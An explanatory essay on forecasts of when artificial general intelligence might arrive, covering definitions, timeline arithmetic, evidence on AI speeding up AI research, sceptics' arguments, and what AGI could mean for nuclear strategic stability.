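# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and what it would change for security

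## What AGI, a timeline and strategic stability mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that could do almost any task a human mind can handle, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates. Several companies say they aim to build one. Forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed, and scholars of international security disagree about how AGI would affect relations between nuclear-armed states. Part of the disagreement in both groups arises because specialists define the key terms differently.

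### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud asked how the military balance would change once states could make weapons with self-copying molecular machines and have AI run their factories and forces. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant machines at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take over from people in nearly any industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

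AI researchers coined the same term independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The book came out under that title in the mid-2000s, and Goertzel spread the term. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion. He preferred the new name to "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He still had doubts about it, noting that no real intelligence is fully general, though one system can be more general than another.

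### Learning and performance

Definitions of AGI are either learning-based or performance-based. A learning-based definition requires the ability to acquire new skills in unfamiliar domains and to carry knowledge between domains, which researchers call transfer. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes an AGI as a system that learns new skills efficiently and copes with unfamiliar situations without retraining for each task. A performance-based definition depends on the tasks or jobs a system can already do, however it came to do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter.

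An example shows how performance-based and learning-based definitions differ. Suppose engineers train one system on 1,000 occupations until it does each of them as well as a competent worker. A second system does many of those jobs badly at first, but it can learn a job it has never met within a few months by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. If the 1,000 occupations cover most of the economy, the first system is an AGI by a performance-based definition. It is not one by a learning-based definition, because engineers must gather fresh data and retrain it whenever a new occupation appears. The second system comes closer to meeting the learning-based definition, even while it is still of little use in most workplaces. The first system might satisfy an employer but not a military general staff, because an enemy will deliberately create situations that nobody trained for.

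In practice, the two systems are hard to tell apart from outside, because both could pass an examination on the 1,000 familiar jobs. IEEE notes that no agreed test would settle whether a system had reached AGI. The two families of definitions also overlap. Gubrud's definition belongs to both, since his machines acquire general knowledge and take over existing work, and some performance-based definitions include learning a new skill among the tasks a system must do well.

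Writers on security mostly favour definitions of AGI based on performance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines the race between the United States and China. Each contributor was free to choose a definition, and most described a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy. That is a reasonable choice for people who want to know what a rival's machines can do at a given time, but it doesn't address how well those machines would perform when conditions change.

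Three neighbouring terms come up constantly, and forecasts for one are not forecasts for another:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term that a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers uses for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally it sets a higher bar than most performance-based definitions of AGI, which ask only for most valuable work.
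- Transformative AI is a matter of effects. The usual definition is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and a collection of narrower systems might manage that without any one of them being an AGI.
- Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, built their analysis of military advantage on superintelligence and not on AGI, because a state might benefit from AGI only gradually, as the technology spread through its economy.

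### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A proper timeline gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date, such as 2030 or 2040, rather than a single predicted date. It usually also leaves some probability that AGI will never arrive. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The tails are the small probabilities of a very early or very late arrival.

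The most quoted example comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A newspaper headline of "AGI expected in 2033" would be misleading, because the forecasters put only 25% on the whole period between 2029 and 2033, and 2033 itself gets a small share of that. They consider arrival by 2029 just as likely as arrival in that later period. The other half of their probability falls after 2033, and the two published figures don't show how it is spread.

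That missing half can matter more than the median. Here are two invented forecasts, both of which match the Metaculus figures exactly:

| Chance that AGI has arrived by | 2029 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 25% | 50% | 85% | 98% |
| Forecast B | 25% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Forecasts A and B have the same headline date. Someone who holds forecast A thinks AGI is nearly certain within a working lifetime, while someone who holds B thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall, and sees a 30% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2060.

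The two also respond differently to the passage of time. Suppose 2029 goes by without AGI and nobody learns anything else. The 25% that had been on the early years drops out, and the remaining 75% has to be scaled up to a whole. The chance of arrival by 2033 is then

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3,

down from a half. The new median falls where the old forecast had reached 62.5%. For forecast A, reading between the columns in a straight line, that is about 2035 or 2036. For forecast B it is about 2045. So a median can slip by a decade without anyone having changed their mind about how AI works. Some slippage of this kind may lie behind the recent movement on Metaculus, where both the 25% and the 50% dates moved two years later in the twelve months before February 2026. The longer trend ran strongly the other way: the median stood at about 2070 in 2020, by the account of Sarma and colleagues.

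A forecast can also be conditional, which means it holds only if something else is true. A median "given that AGI arrives this century" leaves out the cases where it arrives later or never, so it will be earlier than the same person's unconditional median. Other conditional forecasts give the date if investment continues to grow, or if governments restrict the largest training runs. Sarma and colleagues think that officials have underused forecasts partly because so few are conditional. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given decision would raise or lower it. Many forecasts depend on the unstated condition that present investment and progress will continue, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that most of their own analysis assumes this.

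It also matters which event the date refers to. The first AGI in a laboratory could come years before AGI is widely used, and wide use could come years before any visible effect on the economy or the balance of power. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus question too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too lax, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

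### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or by racing to build more arms. The idea took shape after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union to the edge of nuclear war. The Carnegie Moscow Center explains that it centres on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If each side has this ability, firing first is pointless because the attacker would be destroyed minutes later.

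Deterrence depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on how many a state has. Suppose a state has 200 warheads at fixed sites, and a rival is confident of destroying 95% of them in a surprise attack. The state could still retaliate with the remaining ten, and few governments would think any victory worth losing ten cities, so those ten deter the rival. If the rival then finds a way to locate and destroy those ten as well, the arsenal no longer deters a surprise attack, even though it is as large as before. This is why navies put missiles on submarines. Gubrud observes that Cold War strategists regarded the ability to hide a missile submarine in the ocean as profoundly stabilising.

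In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits has a reason to fire them first. Its rival knows this and has the same reason to hurry. Strategists call the absence of this pressure to strike first crisis stability, or first-strike stability. Gubrud's historical example is the late 1950s, when intercontinental missiles cut warning time to minutes and military planners had to assume that a first strike on air and missile bases might leave nothing able to take off.

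Arms-race stability concerns the slower contest in peacetime. Gubrud considers a race unstable when a state can win a significant advantage by surging ahead in numbers or in the next generation of technology. It is stable when a rival will match any extra effort and a small lead makes little difference. Two states with secure submarines can tolerate considerable inequality in their forces. But if the first to field a new weapon could disarm the other, neither can risk coming second, and each has to treat rumours of the other's progress as urgent.

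In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Pollack and Kurita both present these two conditions as the traditional meaning of the term. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined strategic stability more narrowly, as only the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) considers that definition overdue for revision. Some writers use the term much more broadly, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concluded that advocates of strategic stability had never agreed on a single meaning. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which also depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other.

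The theory has always described American policy imperfectly. Thomas Schelling, the strategist most closely associated with it, arguably supplied the thinking behind the arms treaties of 1972. But *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that both Schelling and the United States also wanted nuclear weapons to be useful for coercion, and that the two aims often conflict. A state may value stability and still take an advantage when it can. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think a technology can do, so fear of a disarming strike might lead a rival to attack early even if such a strike is technically impossible.

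### Why planners care about the date

Nuclear forces change slowly. A missile submarine takes many years to design and build, and then serves for decades. Gubrud estimated that a state such as China or India would need "a decade or so" to expand its arsenal to tens of thousands of warheads using conventional technology. Arms control is also slow. The 1972 agreements limiting missile defences and strategic arms came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, and it took another eighteen years for Washington and Moscow to define stability in a joint statement. Software, by contrast, can spread in weeks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

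A submarine programme begun in 2026 would probably deliver its first boat after 2033, the median date for AGI in the Metaculus forecast, and the boat would still be at sea in 2060. Its designers therefore have to decide now whether to assume that it will remain hard to detect. If AGI is forty years away, states have time to find out within the ordinary replacement cycle. If it arrives by 2029, which the same forecasters give a one-in-four chance, states will face it with much the same forces they have today. Acting early is also risky, because a state that enlarges its arsenal as a precaution may start the arms race it wanted to avoid.

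This is why Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be severe and preparation takes time. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues suggest contingency plans with triggers fixed in advance, such as AI systems becoming able to complete several-week software projects unaided. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had left.

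## The case that AGI is a few years away

People who expect AGI before about 2030 mostly base their case on AI doing AI research. If AI already speeds up the work of making better AI, progress should accelerate, and extrapolating from past years will give too late a date for AGI. This view is common at the companies that train the largest models and among a small group of forecasters and safety researchers. In November 2026, several of them moved their predicted dates earlier.

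### Who gives which date

AI company leaders expect AGI in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours, and some expect it in one to four, according to Sarma and colleagues. These leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else. They have also predicted recent progress better than most other groups, though they usually expected too much. But they raise money on the promise of AGI, and few of them give dates for events that outsiders could check.

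At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be able to handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months, according to the news site Observer. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) by March 2028. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards this goal, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Neither date is a forecast of AGI, since software engineering and AI research are only two of many occupations.

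The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, made the most detailed revision. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI, even with the best human team in the world. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this happening before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

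Others spoke of even shorter periods. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both, but adds that most people in the AI safety community still expect such extreme dangers in a few years rather than months. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the defence outlet Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts think superintelligence may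 arrive as soon as 2027.

### The argument in four premises

The people behind these dates differ on details, but most of them accept some version of this argument:

1. AI capability has grown along a trend that researchers can measure.
2. The inputs to that growth, chiefly chips, money and data, will keep growing for at least a few more years.
3. AI now speeds up AI research, so the trend is more likely to steepen than to flatten.
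4. A system that is good enough at AI research will supply whatever abilities AI still lacks, including the ability to learn a new job.

A measurable trend and growing inputs would justify expecting machines to do longer and longer tasks of the kinds they already do. The forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years also depends on the claims about AI research.

### The trend in task length

The most cited trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. METR estimates this for a set of tasks, largely in software engineering because success there is easy to check. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The model succeeds less often on longer tasks, and its 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. METR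 reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains.

A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. Take h = 16 hours and, for illustration, b = 1. The model then succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, but to succeed four times in five it needs tasks of 4 hours or less. An employer who can't check the work will care more about the 4 hours. Either way, the hours measure a person's labour. The machine may need only minutes.

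METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. Models released since 2024 have improved faster, and the online analysis *METR Time Horizons* puts their doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) revised its authors' estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

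Suppose, then, that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about two working days. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4.

An AI model with a one-month horizon has an even chance of finishing a month-long software project alone. Reaching that horizon would take about 14 months if horizons double every four months, or about 24 months if they double every seven. Even at the slower rate, AI would get there before 2030.

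METR also considers estimates above sixteen hours unreliable with its present tasks, because too few of them are long. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which is still few for estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Once a model succeeds at most of them, few failures remain to show where its success rate would fall to half, and that point may lie beyond the longest tasks. A few lucky runs can then move the estimate by many hours. The extrapolation to a work-month therefore starts at the edge of the reliable data and continues for more than three doublings beyond it.

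Nor does anyone know how long a horizon AI would need to fully automate coding. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement alone removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or a little over six months at the doubling rate he prefers. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation, and had begun to rely more on other evidence.

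### Money and chips

There is good evidence that inputs will keep growing over the next year or two. Sarma and colleagues consider computing power one of the more reliable signals in the field because it follows from the economics of hardware and from investors' bets with their own money. Demand inside the companies is also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep those agents for three months.

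The doubts are about what happens afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and human research labour to slow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic's sudden gains in early 2026 may have come from one unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating. Continued growth is uncertain if AGI needs ten more years of rising investment, but a forecast of 2027 or 2028 only requires it for a short while.

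### Does AI speed up AI research?

Both leading companies publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

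OpenAI has since published more detail. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast improvement, but an agent left alone with a day's work still fails about two times in three. An intern who handles tasks of several days must therefore be getting a lot of help. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

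The best evidence on how much all this speeds up progress overall comes from four METR researchers, who spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 of its staff, and published their findings on 5 November 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of a broad capability index, they estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Their overall judgement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against the explanation that Todd had raised. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI.

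The estimate is less certain than the headline number suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. That drop fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had been behind and was partly catching up. But the 1.4 figure may understate the change, since other companies have stronger models in-house that outsiders can't measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate real improvement, and that the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

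Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in a later one for Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders can't check that difference. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

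Staff estimates of AI's effect on productivity are unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a survey it published in May, respondents said AI doubled the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) had also objected that Anthropic's February risk report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

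Still, AI almost certainly speeds up AI research somewhat. METR found that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, which matches OpenAI's figures. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" category for AI self-improvement under its own safety rules, the first model it has released with that rating.

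### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Doubling the pace would bring forward every later milestone, but it wouldn't by itself produce the runaway progress that Cotra and Kokotajlo fear. Runaway progress requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Better AI speeds up research, but the remaining problems get harder, so each gain takes more research than the last.

AI progress accelerates if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than it increases the research needed for the next gain. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of capability makes research 1.4 times as fast, and that the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 10.3, 8.8 and 7.6 months. If the two numbers are swapped, the first three doublings take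 about 12, 14 and 16.3 months, so progress slows even though AI helps more with each doubling. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only singularity if better software can sustain it without more chips.

An AI researcher with a good idea still has to wait for computers to run the experiments that test it. Lifland and colleagues therefore argue that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a far bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of research labour while computing power stayed fixed, making progress 1.7 times as fast would require 1.7², or about 2.9, times the labour.

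METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no significant limit on algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months. If that is right, the accelerating case is plausible. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and expressed little confidence in its final position. Its judgement on this central question is an informed one, but readers cannot test it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

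### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project has turned this reasoning into a numerical model. Its first milestone, the automated coder, is reached when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Faster coding lets researchers build and run experiments more quickly, but someone must still decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the project calls research taste. When AI surpasses people at this too, it reaches the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. After that comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Only this last milestone is close to what most people mean by AGI.

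The group's dates have moved in both directions:

| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in the scenario *AI 2027* | Automated coding, then superintelligence | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the authors) | Likely in 2027 |
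| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (range across the authors) | 35–65% before 2028 |

The *AI 2027* row needs some care because the group's own timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, according to a post by Kokotajlo quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace.

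Since August the group has preferred to forecast the date of the automated coder from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady interval. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2. A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff produced an average of 4. The forecast date is nearly four doubling periods later if today's uplift is 1.2 than if it is 4.

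METR's report then implied a larger speed-up from AI than the model had considered likely. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The group then discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining ones had a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, or somewhat later if they also had to match a lower speed-up in May. Simpler methods, such as extending Anthropic's own automation figures in a straight line, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

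Several methods giving similar dates looks like strong confirmation, but most of them draw on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's figures or on what staff report about themselves. An error in those sources would shift several of the results together. The filtering also depends on taking METR's estimate more or less at face value. Suppose the true chance of such a speed-up had been 4%, that METR would report one 70% of the time if it were real, and that it would report one 15% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance that the speed-up was real would be

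(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 16%.

These error rates are invented, and a defender would say that the original 4% was the mistake. OpenAI's figures and the growing use of coding agents give that reply some support. But with the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. That is the top of the range the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected for 2026, and it would not require a dramatic revision.

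### From an AI researcher to AGI

The weakest premise is that AI good at AI research will supply every ability still missing. There is hardly any direct evidence for this, because nobody has yet built such an AI. The evidence for acceleration is also incomplete, but it is at least evidence of something under way.

Lasting learning is a technical problem, so it is reasonable to think that a large number of fast, capable AI researchers might solve it sooner than people would. They wouldn't need to have the ability themselves, just as an aircraft engineer doesn't need to be able to fly. They might also avoid the problem by making it cheap to retrain a system for each new occupation, which could be enough to meet a performance-based definition of AGI.

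But research goes fastest where results can be scored quickly. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It may take months of work to show whether a system can take up an unfamiliar job and keep improving at it. If each trial takes six months and has to build on the last, ten trials take five years, however quickly the researchers think in between. Running trials side by side or in simulated workplaces would shorten this, but nobody has measured by how much. The AI Futures forecasts allow for some delay. All of them rate a superhuman AI researcher as likely in 2027, but their probabilities for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

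## The case that AGI is further off

People who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030 give four reasons. Some think present methods lack an ability that more computing power won't supply. Others expect the money, chips and electricity behind recent progress to run short. A third group thinks institutions will take decades to adopt capable machines, even after a technical breakthrough. And many people point out that AI researchers have promised AGI before. These reasons are independent of each other. For example, a chip shortage would delay AGI even if present methods were sufficient.

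### Something is missing from present methods

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of what a child learns by handling things. He wants machines to have a world model, which would let them predict the results of an action before taking it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made a similar case in a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), in the chapter on robots and other AI with bodies. It argued that writers leave out common sense because they assume their readers have it, and that watching videos doesn't teach a machine how to act. But the association was less pessimistic than LeCun. It saw no intrinsic obstacle to building machines with bodies and human-level ability, and thought researchers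 might already have some or most of the building blocks.

LeCun's best-known argument is arithmetical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. But this assumes that a model can't recover from an error, which is doubtful. Recent models write out their reasoning at length and often go back to fix mistakes. Agents now finish software tasks that would take a person many hours, which would be close to impossible if they couldn't recover from errors. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 has therefore largely undermined this argument, though not LeCun's point about learning from text.

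A criticism from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has held up better. He argues that language models do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, so users can't tell in advance which answers to trust. Marcus favours combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic that people can check. Many researchers agree with him. In a survey for the AAAI report, 62% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is hard to say whether events have proved them right, because today's agents write and run programs, which are symbolic tools, but a neural network decides when to use them.

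In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He had seen how long a self-driving car takes to get from a good demonstration to a product. The demonstration works 90% of the time, and each further "nine" of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. If each nine takes two years, a system that is 90% reliable needs six more years to reach 99.99%. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, two years after the Metaculus median, so he is sceptical mainly compared with the AI companies.

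He also said that agents lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended. An employee who is told about a mistake usually does better the next time, but a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same however many jobs it does. The model can keep notes and reread them, but reading notes isn't enough to master a skill such as negotiation.

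*Agent Economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to work out what this costs. It uses an idea from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an agent's success as having a half-life. If an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of H hours, its chance on a task of t hours is 2^(−t/H), and a buyer has to pay for 2^(t/H) attempts on average. Suppose one attempt costs a fraction c of a person's price. The agent is then cheaper only for tasks shorter than

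H × log₂(1/c).

If the half-life is 16 hours and the price is 1/32 of the human price, the limit is 80 hours. Halving the price raises the limit only to 96 hours, while doubling the half-life raises it to 160. The post concludes that half-life matters far more than price, and that lengthening the half-life requires a breakthrough in continual learning, which some people think is 5 to 20 years away.

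The arithmetic holds if the buyer can recognise a failure at no cost. The claim about the breakthrough is harder to accept, because METR's 50% time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models complete about half the time, have doubled every few months since 2024 without any publicly known breakthrough in continual learning. A narrower worry remains about jobs in which knowledge builds up over months, since most of METR's tasks start without context from earlier work.

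Those who expect AGI soon reply that a company could retrain its model every few weeks on records of the model's work. Every copy would then learn what any one copy had learned, which no human workforce can manage. Retraining would help less in jobs that change faster than the company can retrain, or that leave few records to train on.

### The survey of AI researchers

In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Sceptics quote this figure more often than any other. The panel behind the report listed what it thought was missing, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. AI systems' time horizons have lengthened since then, which has weakened the point about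 planning more than those about learning and memory.

A panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. Of the respondents, about 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Academics have less to gain from promising AGI than company staff do, but they have less access to unreleased models.

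Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with bodies, while the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports 36% for its own questions. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. That is enough to rule out chance, but these people chose to answer and may hold stronger views than the rest of the field.

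The wording of the question matters more than the sample, because the question concerned a method and gave no date. A respondent could consistently doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI in 2029, if they expected someone to invent the missing part by then. The case for short timelines relies on AI researchers, human or artificial, inventing it. The survey also came early in the development of models that reason at length before answering, so "current approaches" in 2025 did not mean what it means now. TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticising the vast investments in scaling, but his objection was to a strategy. The survey is good evidence that many researchers expected the field to need new ideas, but it provides little evidence about how long those ideas will take.

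### Computing power gets harder to buy

Ord accepts that scaling has worked, and argues that it is becoming too expensive. He told 80,000 Hours that each halving of the error left in a language model's predictions takes about a million times more computing power. In symbols,

error ∝ C^(−α), with α = log 2 / log 1,000,000 ≈ 0.05,

where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore removes only about 11% of the error. Companies have already paid for one such millionfold increase. They would need another for the next halving, and by the one after that, Ord said, it is "probably game over". However, small reductions in prediction error have often brought large gains in what models can do, so the formula describes the cost of scaling better than its benefits.

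Companies have since put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Ord (2025) concluded in *How well does RL scale?* that this method also scales "surprisingly poorly". Most of the gain comes from letting models think for longer about each problem. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer thinking adds to the cost every time someone uses the model.

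Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's graphs show AI models completing longer and longer tasks but not what the work costs, which he thought almost nobody was asking about. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and were producing about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. By his figures, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 25 times the cost for 2.7 times the length. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its range, more than a human engineer, and still failed half the time.

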